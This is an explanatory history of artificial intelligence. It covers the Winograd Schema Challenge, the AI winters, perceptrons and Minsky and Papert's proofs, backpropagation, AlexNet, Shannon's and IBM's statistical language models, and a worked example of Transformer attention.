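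For several years the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on the 60 preliminary questions. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge, but their builders had encoded only what the published examples required, so the programs did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018, systems built on Google's language model BERT still did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

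Then the scores rose within months. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both teams fine-tuned a pretrained language model on pronoun problems. Such a model can answer without being given a rule about containers. It replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version with the higher probability.

Other researchers found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so associations this simple cannot explain a score of 90%. Leaked answers and lenient marking may account for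 more. When critics corrected for such problems, the models' scores fell significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers and Gary Marcus, accepted that they had been wrong to assume a machine must use common sense, as people do, to work out what a pronoun refers to. They concluded that passing the test had not shown common sense, and noted that models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. As a better test, they suggested asking a system to read a long document and answer questions freely, or to carry out a new task from instructions. Language models now do both every day, with some errors, so the failure to find common sense in the models of 2019 is weak evidence about those of 2026.

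### Broken promises

The founders of symbolic AI had expected to finish long before this. In 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought they would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, reportedly forecast a machine with the general intelligence of an average person by the mid- to late 1970s. Simon's prediction is in print, but Minsky's comes second-hand from popular histories such as Brewminate's *The Perceptron AI Promised Human Like Machines in 1958*.

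By the early 1970s AI had plainly fallen short of its promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a highly critical report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical automation and of research on the brain, but not of attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. In the usual account, his report destroyed British support for AI, made American funders more sceptical and brought on the first "AI winter", a period when money and interest fell sharply. Wikipedia's *AI winter*, for example, describes two leading researchers as survivors of the 1970s winter.

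Haigh disagrees, pointing out in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh. The American cuts had a separate cause. Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 it barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Meanwhile the field kept growing. The AI section of the main American computing society had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

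These membership figures measure interest rather than funding, so they cannot rule out a fall in research grants. Haigh allows that the few famous laboratories that had relied on generous ARPA funding may have suffered, and their staff wrote most of the memoirs. His evidence is enough to reject a general AI winter in the 1970s, but not to show that the leading laboratories escaped hardship.

In the early 1980s, XCON's savings helped start an investment boom that later collapsed. One veteran recalled that about one new expert system company appeared each week. Japan announced a large programme to build intelligent computers, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, campaigned for the United States to match it. In 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a big AI programme whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

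At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which all of this failed within five years, funding disappeared and everybody renamed their projects. He noted that some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. It happened much as he described. The market for computers designed to run Lisp collapsed in 1987, and at the end of that year the Pentagon's agency gave up its autonomous vehicle project.

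Expert systems were expensive to keep running. Companies that had bought them to spend less on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

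### Did the failures teach researchers to expect little?

The failures made researchers more modest in their stated goals. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained of a retreat into specialised problems and wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." In 1994 David Brée, the head of an AI group at Manchester, described the field to Haigh as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success. Many researchers avoided the name AI and called their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

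It is much harder to show that these memories made people underestimate language models in 2021. Those who explained their mistakes, such as Eli Lifland and Geoffrey Hinton, gave other reasons. Many forecasters in Steinhardt's contest may also have known little about this history.

Disappointment doesn't reliably produce caution either. The boom of the 1980s began only a few years after the failures of the 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that such setbacks had done little to deter AI researchers. It also reports that many experts were wondering whether current methods were reaching their limits, and considers another AI winter possible. So people were thinking about the old pattern at the time, but this doesn't show that it shaped their forecasts.

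The influence of symbolic AI's theory of language is better documented. Levesque and colleagues wrote that a large body of text would probably not be enough to pass their test, and they gave the theory as their reason. Anyone who agreed with them had grounds to expect language models to stall, however fast computers became. But language models had passed the test by the end of 2019, more than a year and a half before the forecasting contest began, so by then the theory was a weak reason for low expectations.

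### Where symbolic methods survive

Many of these techniques are still in use, often under other names. Businesses run large numbers of if-then rules, which they started calling "business logic" in the 1990s. Rules also protect computer networks from intruders.

Search remains important in games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, combined search with neural networks. The networks suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a tree search followed the most promising lines of play several moves ahead. Earlier programs had failed because there were too many branches to search, but AlphaGo's networks had learned from millions of positions which ones to ignore.

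In mathematics, rule-based programs now check proofs that neural networks find. One such program, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. If a proof uses "if A then B" to conclude B without establishing A, Lean rejects it. Lean applies the same rules whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, so researchers in 2026 use it to verify long AI-written proofs that few people would have time to read. They still have to read the theorem's statement themselves, because Lean cannot check whether it expresses the problem they meant to solve.

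## How do neural networks learn, and why were they set aside for so long?

Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write rules for them as people did for expert systems. Researchers were building neural networks in the 1950s, alongside the first symbolic programs, and the language models of 2021 to 2023 used a later version of the same idea. But most leading AI researchers paid neural networks little attention from the mid-1960s until 2012, apart from a revival that began in the 1980s.

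### The perceptron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a simplified mathematical model of a nerve cell. In the form later researchers used, the cell adds up its weighted inputs, as the units of a language model do, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or".

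A person still had to choose the weights and thresholds. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, found a way for a machine to set them itself, and in 1958 he published a design called the perceptron. After each example, its learning rule does one of three things:

- If the answer was right, it changes nothing.
- If the unit should have fired but didn't, it raises the weight of every input that was on.
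- If the unit fired but shouldn't have, it lowers the weight of every input that was on.

For example, a unit with both weights at 0 and a threshold of 0.5 can learn "or" in two corrections. When only the left input is on, the total is 0 and the unit wrongly stays off, so the rule raises the left weight to 1. When only the right input is on, the same error leads the rule to raise the right weight to 1. The unit then gives the correct answer for all four combinations of inputs. (The full rule also adjusts the threshold.) Rosenblatt's group proved that if any set of weights can do a task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

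Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, had a crude camera made of 400 light sensors, along with 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Fixed, random wiring connected the sensors to a middle layer of units, and the adjustable weights connected that layer to the outputs. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) report in *Neurons Spike Back* that electric motors changed the weights by turning dials. Some modern accounts describe the perceptron as a single artificial neuron, but *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) points out that Rosenblatt's network had 1,000.

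The US Navy, which paid for the project, announced it in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and trained it to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field. It was right 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he himself had described the perceptron as "capable of having original ideas".

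The perceptron had learned much less than the newspapers suggested. It treated two pictures as alike if they activated many of the same sensors. A square on the left shares no sensors with a square on the right, so a perceptron that had learned to recognise one would not recognise the other. Rosenblatt admitted this in a 1962 book, where he also listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

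### What one layer cannot do

Extra layers matter because one layer cannot handle even some very simple tasks. "Exclusive or" means one or the other but not both, so a unit that computes it should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit fires when its total is greater than *t*, so it would need to satisfy four conditions:

1. Neither input is on, and it stays silent: 0 ≤ *t*
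2. Only the left input is on, and it fires: *a* > *t*
3. Only the right input is on, and it fires: *b* > *t*
4. Both inputs are on, and it stays silent: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. By condition 1, *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, and therefore *a* + *b* > *t*. That contradicts condition 4. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

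A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes "or" and another computes "and", with the weights and thresholds given earlier. An output unit then gives the "or" unit a weight of 1 and the "and" unit a weight of −1, and fires if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
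| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call the units in the middle hidden units. The engineer J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" in a 1961 review to explain both the limitation and the remedy, and added that nobody had a general method for training the middle layer. A person can work out by hand what the two hidden units should do for "exclusive or", but not what thousands of them should do to read handwriting. Rosenblatt's rule doesn't help, because it can correct a unit only if the right answer for that unit is known, and the examples give the right answer only for the outputs.

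### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky built a small neural network in 1951. He had gone to high school with Rosenblatt, and by the early 1960s the two were arguing at conferences. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such machines could and could not do.

People often remember the book as the proof that a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or". That was already well known, and it did not apply directly to Rosenblatt's machine, because one of the fixed units in its middle layer might happen to compute "and". Minsky and Papert instead asked how much of the picture each of those fixed units would have to see. To tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, they proved, at least one unit must have a connection to every sensor. ("Exclusive or" is the same problem with only two sensors.)

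They also studied whether a perceptron could tell if a figure is in one piece. A simplified version of their argument uses three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both uprights go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. The figure is in one piece only if one upright goes up and the other goes down.

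If the bars are so long that no unit receives input from both ends, turning the left upright down changes the total by some amount *a*, whichever way the right one points. Likewise, turning the right one down changes it by *b*. If the total is *c* when both point up, the perceptron has to satisfy *c* ≤ *t*, *c* + *a* > *t*, *c* + *b* > *t* and *c* + *a* + *b* ≤ *t*. The middle two add up to 2*c* + *a* + *b* > 2*t*, while the outer two add up to 2*c* + *a* + *b* ≤ 2*t*. This is the same contradiction as before, and it holds however many units the machine has.

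These theorems are sound, but they cover only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. *Chapter 9*, from a set of university lecture notes, lists the theorems beside the false conclusions that people drew from them. For instance, nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train several layers, and people came to believe that no such method existed. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) quotes Minsky joking in 1994 that the book was "often cited but never read".

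David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected that the tests were unfair. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the perceptron was supposed to imitate human perception. His objection is fair for odd and even numbers but weaker for connected figures, because people can usually tell one object from two. Rosenblatt himself had called separating a figure from its background one of the most baffling obstacles he faced.

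Minsky and Papert did want to change where funding went. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and said that money and effort had been going to misleading attempts at practical uses. He also protested that more than half of their book reported surprising things that perceptrons *can* do. He thought AI researchers wanted to know whether neural networks were good or bad, so they read a study of one simple kind as a verdict on all of them.

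### Leaving before the book came out

Two of the three main American neural network projects had given up several years before the book appeared, although Cardon and colleagues call it an excommunication, after which researchers abandoned neural networks. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group could reliably train one layer and spent years looking for a way to train two. Widrow later recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 he had moved to antennas that learned to ignore interference. Other engineers used his single-layer rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines and speed up modems, with great commercial success.

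The Stanford Research Institute's Minos machine had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 kinds. After 75 training passes through these slides, it was still making about five mistakes per pass when the projector broke. Around 1966 the team switched to a robot controlled by symbolic programs and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them Lisp.

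Minsky may still bear some responsibility despite the dates, because he had been making the same arguments in print and at conferences since about 1960. But Widrow and the Minos team said they left because they could not train more than one layer. Rosenblatt kept trying until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Meanwhile, symbolic AI became the official definition of the field. *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963 because its editors found the progress "barely discernible". According to *Communications of the ACM*, AI textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks by the time AI became a standard part of computer science courses in the 1980s.

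Neural networks disappeared more completely from AI than from science as a whole, because research on machines that learn from examples survived under other names, particularly in engineering departments. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) shows that pattern recognition researchers already formed a separate community from AI by the mid-1950s, with their own ideas about what learning was for.

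### Backpropagation

The missing method was backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, however many layers lie between that weight and the output. It needs units that respond gradually. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the answer, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve solves this.

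The method relies on the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects along a chain of quantities. If a small change in one quantity causes a change 3 times as large in a second, and a change in the second causes a change 2 times as large in a third, then the third changes by 6 times as much as the first.

Take the smallest possible example, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit's value is 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The right answer is 2. (Here the units simply pass on their totals. In a real network, each also applies a curve, whose slope is one more factor to multiply by.) As the measure of error, take half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, which is 0.5. Training then proceeds as follows:

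1. Start at the output. Raising it slightly would raise the error by 3 − 2, or 1, times as much.
2. The output is the second weight times the hidden value, which is 1. Raising the second weight would therefore raise the error by 1 × 1 = 1 times as much.
3. Step back to the hidden unit. The second weight, 3, multiplies its value, so raising that value would raise the error by 1 × 3 = 3 times as much.
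4. The hidden value is the first weight times the input, which is 2. Raising the first weight would raise the error by 3 × 2 = 6 times as much.
5. Move each weight a little way in the opposite direction, for example by one hundredth of these figures. The second weight falls from 3 to 2.99 and the first from 0.5 to 0.44.

The hidden value is now 0.88 and the output about 2.63. The error has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.2. The first weight changed six times as much as the second because it had six times as much effect on the error.

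In a larger network, a hidden unit may affect the output along many paths, and the procedure adds up these effects. It calculates the total once for each unit and reuses it for all the weights that lead into that unit. One backward pass therefore gives the correction for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Testing each weight separately in a network with a million weights would take a million runs.

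Several people discovered this independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general calculation in 1970 as a way to study rounding errors, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos set it out in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and Yann LeCun published a version in 1985. The psychologist David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. They showed that the hidden units came to represent useful features that nobody had specified.

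Researchers still dispute who deserves credit for backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who leads a research group in Lugano, Switzerland, has argued for years that Hinton and his colleagues receive honours that belong to earlier inventors, especially Linnainmaa. Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had rediscovered it after people in other fields. Linnainmaa clearly described the calculation first, but the 1986 paper had much more influence on what followed because it persuaded other researchers to train networks this way.

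Backpropagation did not convince everyone at once. In one demonstration from 1986, a network learned "exclusive or" after seeing each of the four combinations of inputs 558 times, or 2,232 presentations in all. Papert asked whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. A single-layer network could never have learned this function, but the slow training suggested that larger tasks would need a lot of computing.

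### Digits, memory and a long winter

The most successful early application was at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where LeCun trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. He used 9,298 digits from the US Postal Service and a design called a convolutional network. Its first layer applies the same weights to each small patch of the image, so weights that respond to a vertical stroke do so wherever the stroke is. This largely removed the perceptron's difficulty with squares that moved. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the Bell Labs system into its cheque-reading machines.

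Networks with many layers were harder to train. As a correction passes back through the network, it is multiplied by the slope of each unit on its path, and units then usually used an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most one quarter. After ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink a correction to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information from each step to the next, have the same problem over long sequences. If each step keeps 90% of the correction, about one part in 38,000 is left after a hundred steps.

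In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM) that avoided this problem. It has memory cells whose contents carry over unchanged unless something is added to them, so a correction can pass back through many steps without shrinking. The network also learns when to write to a cell and when to read from it. This lets it connect a word with one that came much earlier.

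Neural networks remained unfashionable despite these inventions. From 1992 they faced strong competition from the support-vector machine, which sorts examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. It worked very well on small datasets. Its error is also convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so training is certain to find the best answer. A neural network's error has many low points, and training may stop at one that is not the lowest.

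Cardon and colleagues date the leanest years from 1995 to 2007. The small group around Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and LeCun, who later moved to New York University, had little institutional support except from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. One computer vision researcher recalled that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited the researcher's laboratory as a guest professor. Reviewers rejected papers because the networks were not convex. In 2007 the main machine learning conference turned down the group's proposals, so they held their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

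The first large success after this came in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a neural network to Microsoft and within months matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. That year, other researchers found that graphics cards, made for video games, could train a network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

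ImageNet was a huge collection of photographs organised by the computer scientist Li Fei-Fei, who paid thousands of people online to label them. Entrants in its annual contest trained programs on about 1.2 million of the pictures, and the programs then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

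Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Their paper with Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), reports an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The network had eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters, and it took five or six days to train on two graphics cards.

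The researcher who told Cardon and colleagues about the lunch also described Krizhevsky presenting the result that October. Specialists had spent about ten years designing ways for a program to pick out edges, corners and other features, and they could explain every step. Krizhevsky, a newcomer, had beaten them with what the researcher called "a big black box". They protested that it could not work and asked whether it would still recognise an object that had moved. The researcher said Krizhevsky did not even understand the question, and LeCun stood up at the back to answer for him. Li asked LeCun whether the models were really so different, and he said they were "exactly the same" as the ones he had invented in the 1980s.

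The researcher got some details wrong. He gave the winning error rate as 17%, and said that Krizhevsky, a graduate student, was "like 17". LeCun exaggerated slightly in his reply too, because AlexNet's units used a simpler curve that shrank corrections less, and the network had a new way to avoid memorizing its examples. But the basic design and training method were indeed more than twenty years old, and AlexNet combined them with new data and computing power. Ten years later, experienced forecasters were again surprised by how much an established kind of network could do with better data and more computing power.

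### Weak results or exclusion?

Cardon and colleagues also measured how the two schools' standing changed from 1935 to 2005. They collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI from Web of Science, a research database, and compared how many from each group were cited in each period. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI led from the 1960s until about 1990, and neural networks again held a clear lead from the mid-1990s.

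This last change seems to conflict with the stories of rejection, which come from the same years. One likely explanation is that the search covered every science. Engineers, chemists and others cited a great deal of work on neural networks in the 1990s, while the leading machine learning conferences were turning it away. The search terms for symbolic AI included "expert system", so the collapse of the expert-system market would also have shifted the balance. Support-vector machines, the networks' real competitors by then, were in neither group. The figures show that neural networks were never as obscure as their champions remember, but they are weak evidence of how those champions were treated at the conferences that mattered to them.

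Weak results are a good explanation for why neural networks were set aside in the 1960s. Minos could not learn 75 slides, nobody could train a second layer, and the people who knew these machines best chose to leave. But the neglect soon went further than the evidence justified. The Pentagon, the largest funder of American AI research, gave most of its AI money to a few symbolic laboratories, which also had the best computers. The Minos team did not get its own digital computer until 1964. Students whose textbooks left out neural networks had no reason to look for a way to train a second layer, and Werbos's thesis had little effect for a decade.

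Computers were fast enough for someone to refute Minsky and Papert's guess about extra layers long before 1986. The 2,232 presentations that taught a network "exclusive or" involve so little arithmetic that a 1960s machine could have done it in well under an hour. Practical uses would still have had to wait, because reading postcodes required the computers of the late 1980s, and recognising photographs required a labelled collection that nobody could have assembled before the internet.

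The case that neural networks were excluded is stronger for the years after 1995, because reviewers were rejecting them for lacking a mathematical guarantee rather than for performing poorly. Most of the testimony comes from people who took part in the revival and had reason to remember the opposition as foolish, but the man who described LeCun's lonely lunch was one of those who hadn't wanted to go. He recalled that whenever LeCun said his ten-layer network did as well as a support-vector machine, colleagues reasonably asked why they should switch. LeCun answered, correctly, that there wasn't enough data yet, but he had no way to prove it until ImageNet.

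## How did predicting the next word lead to a conversational assistant?

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand, but a language model can learn from unlabelled text. In the 1940s, researchers began using statistical patterns in text to predict what comes next, decades before anyone built a chatbot that way.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wanted to measure how much information a text contains. In 1948 he showed that a random procedure could produce a crude imitation of English. He picked a word at random from a book, opened the book at another page, read on until the same word appeared, and wrote down the word after it. He then searched for that new word in the same way, and so on. One string he made this way begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Any two neighbouring words could occur in normal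 English, but the string as a whole has no meaning.

Counting the word pairs in advance gives the same result with less searching. In the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat ate the fish", the word "the" occurs four times, followed twice by "cat", once by "mat" and once by "fish", so the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After "cat", it gives "sat" and "ate" probabilities of 0.5 each. It always writes "on" after "sat" and "the" after "on".

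Starting from "the", this model writes "the cat sat on the fish" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.25, or one in sixteen. That sentence is grammatical but does not appear in the text. The model can never write "the cat sat and ate the fish", because "and" never follows "sat" in the twelve-word text.

Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon tested how well a person could predict text. His wife Mary guessed a passage from a detective story one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. When she was wrong, he told her the right letter and she went on to the next. She guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly, or 69%. People usually made their mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. Shannon thought people could guess so well because anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount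 about its statistics, from familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar.

Shannon expressed predictability in bits. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. He estimated that English carries only about one bit per letter, based on the guesses of a reader who could see the previous 100 letters. This estimate is rough because it relies largely on guesses at passages from one biography of Thomas Jefferson. Apart from the units, it measures the same thing as the loss that developers now use to evaluate language models.

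### Speech recognition without a grammar

Fred Jelinek took over IBM's new speech recognition group in 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he recalled that IBM feared computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and chose to work on speech recognition because it expected the technology to need a lot of computing.

Jelinek had trained in information theory, the field Shannon founded, and he treated speech as a message that arrives garbled. If *A* is the recorded sound and *W* is a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the *W* that makes this product largest:

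P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of that sound if the speaker said those words. P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words at all. If the sound fits "I ate two apples" and "I ate too apples" equally well, but the first is a hundred times more likely in English, the program chooses the first. Jelinek's group called the part that estimates P(*W*) the "language model", a term still used today.

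The group thought that P(*W*) ought to depend on English grammar. A linguist on loan to them said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but never did. The group counted trigrams instead, recording how often each word followed each pair of words. This required a lot of text, and the web did not exist yet. The largest source, according to Communications of the ACM, was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had put into machine-readable form while defending itself in antitrust cases.

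Even that was far too little to cover the possible trigrams. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and 100 million words contain at most 100 million of them. A trigram that never occurred would get a probability of zero, so the program could never recognize it. Jelinek and his colleagues solved this by mixing the trigram frequency with the frequencies of pairs and of single words. In the text about the cat, "and" never follows "sat", but it is one word in twelve. With a weight of 0.9 on pairs and 0.1 on single words, the probability of "and" after "sat" would be 0.1 × 1/12, or about 0.008, instead of zero.

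By 1984 the system could take dictation with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports a typical accuracy of over 94% for words in its vocabulary. Speakers had to pause after each word, and the group trained the system separately for each speaker. Communications of the ACM describes a mainframe working overnight on every sentence, but IBM's summary calls the system real-time, so the overnight runs were probably on an earlier version.

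Jelinek is famous for joking that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. But by his own account, the group's linguists went back to their old department, and he and his colleagues remained "sure" that a grammatical approach would be better. In 1987 they paid for a large collection of English sentences with hand-marked grammar, so that a program could learn from the examples. They also tried giving the model labels for nouns and verbs, which did not help. Because IBM's group wanted grammar to work, grammar's failure to improve on simple counts is more convincing than the joke.

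This success mattered because researchers had believed that a program needed knowledge of the world to deal with sentences such as "Time flies like an arrow". IBM's program could transcribe such a sentence without any facts about insects, using only statistics on which words tend to occur together. Transcribing a sentence does not require understanding it, so the result left open whether harder tasks would need encoded knowledge.

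In 1987 the IBM group turned to a harder task, translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. A conference reviewer rejected their first results in 1988, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". But by about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language.

### Replacing counts with neural networks

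A model based on counts treats every word as unrelated to every other. It can be trained on "the cat sat on the mat" a thousand times without learning that "dog" can be used in the same way as "cat". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that overcame this. It represented each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, and predicted the next word from the vectors of the few words before it. Backpropagation adjusted the vectors along with the network's other parameters. Words that occur in similar places, such as "cat" and "dog", ended up with similar vectors, so training on sentences about cats also improved predictions about dogs.

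The network was slow to train. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google removed most of it, keeping only what was needed to learn good vectors, which let them train on billions of words. The vectors turned out to reflect relationships between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Other researchers could use these vectors in their own programs. But each word had only one vector, even if it had several meanings, so "flies" had the same vector in "time flies" and "fruit flies".

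Recurrent networks could use context because they carried information from one word to the next. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of the students behind AlexNet, and two colleagues at Google used two of them to translate. One network took in an English sentence and condensed it into a single vector, and the other produced a French sentence from that vector. The two sentences could therefore differ in length and word order. However, the vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so long sentences were hard to fit into it.

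The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio found a remedy, which became known as attention. Their program kept a vector for every word of the original sentence. Before writing each word of the translation, it calculated how relevant each original word was and averaged their vectors, giving more weight to the more relevant words. To write the French word "chat", it could put most of the weight on "cat", however long the sentence was.

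Recurrent networks still had to process a sentence one word at a time, so they made poor use of graphics cards, which can do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the recurrence and relied on attention to connect the words. The Transformer processes all the words of a training sentence simultaneously. It also connects the first word to the fiftieth in one step instead of forty-nine, so corrections have fewer steps in which to shrink. However, it must compare every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

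On a standard test of English-to-French translation, the Transformer slightly beat the best earlier system, which combined several networks, and needed only about one fiftieth of the computation to train. Its training took three and a half days on eight graphics cards.

### Attention with three tokens

A Transformer first gives each token a vector and adds numbers that mark its position, because attention alone takes no account of word order. It then multiplies each token's vector by three different grids of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The value holds the information that passes between them. The formula is:

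Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. *QK*ᵀ is the table of scores for every query with every key, and *d* is how many numbers a key contains. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

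Suppose the text is "the fruit flies" and the three tokens have these invented queries, keys and values:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| fruit | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 10, 0 |
| flies | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 10 |

The calculation for "flies" has four steps:

1. Multiply its query by each key, number by number, and add up. For "fruit" this is 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4. For "flies" itself it is 2, and for "the" it is 0.
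2. Divide by √*d*. Each key has four numbers, so divide by 2. The scores become 0 for "the", 2 for "fruit" and 1 for "flies".
3. Apply softmax. The powers of *e* are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245.
4. Add up the values in these proportions. The first number is 0.090×1 + 0.665×10 + 0.245×0 = 6.74, and the second is 0.090×1 + 0.665×0 + 0.245×10 = 2.54.

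The result for "flies" is (6.74, 2.54), and most of it comes from "fruit". Later parts of the network can therefore treat this "flies" as an insect. The mixture would be different after "time", whereas a single fixed vector for "flies" would be the same in both contexts.

A model that learns by predicting the next token must not use that token to make the prediction, so the program gives all later tokens a weight of zero. "Fruit" can use only "the" and itself. Both score 2 before the division, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the result is (5.5, 0.5). "The" can use only itself, so it keeps its value of (1, 1).

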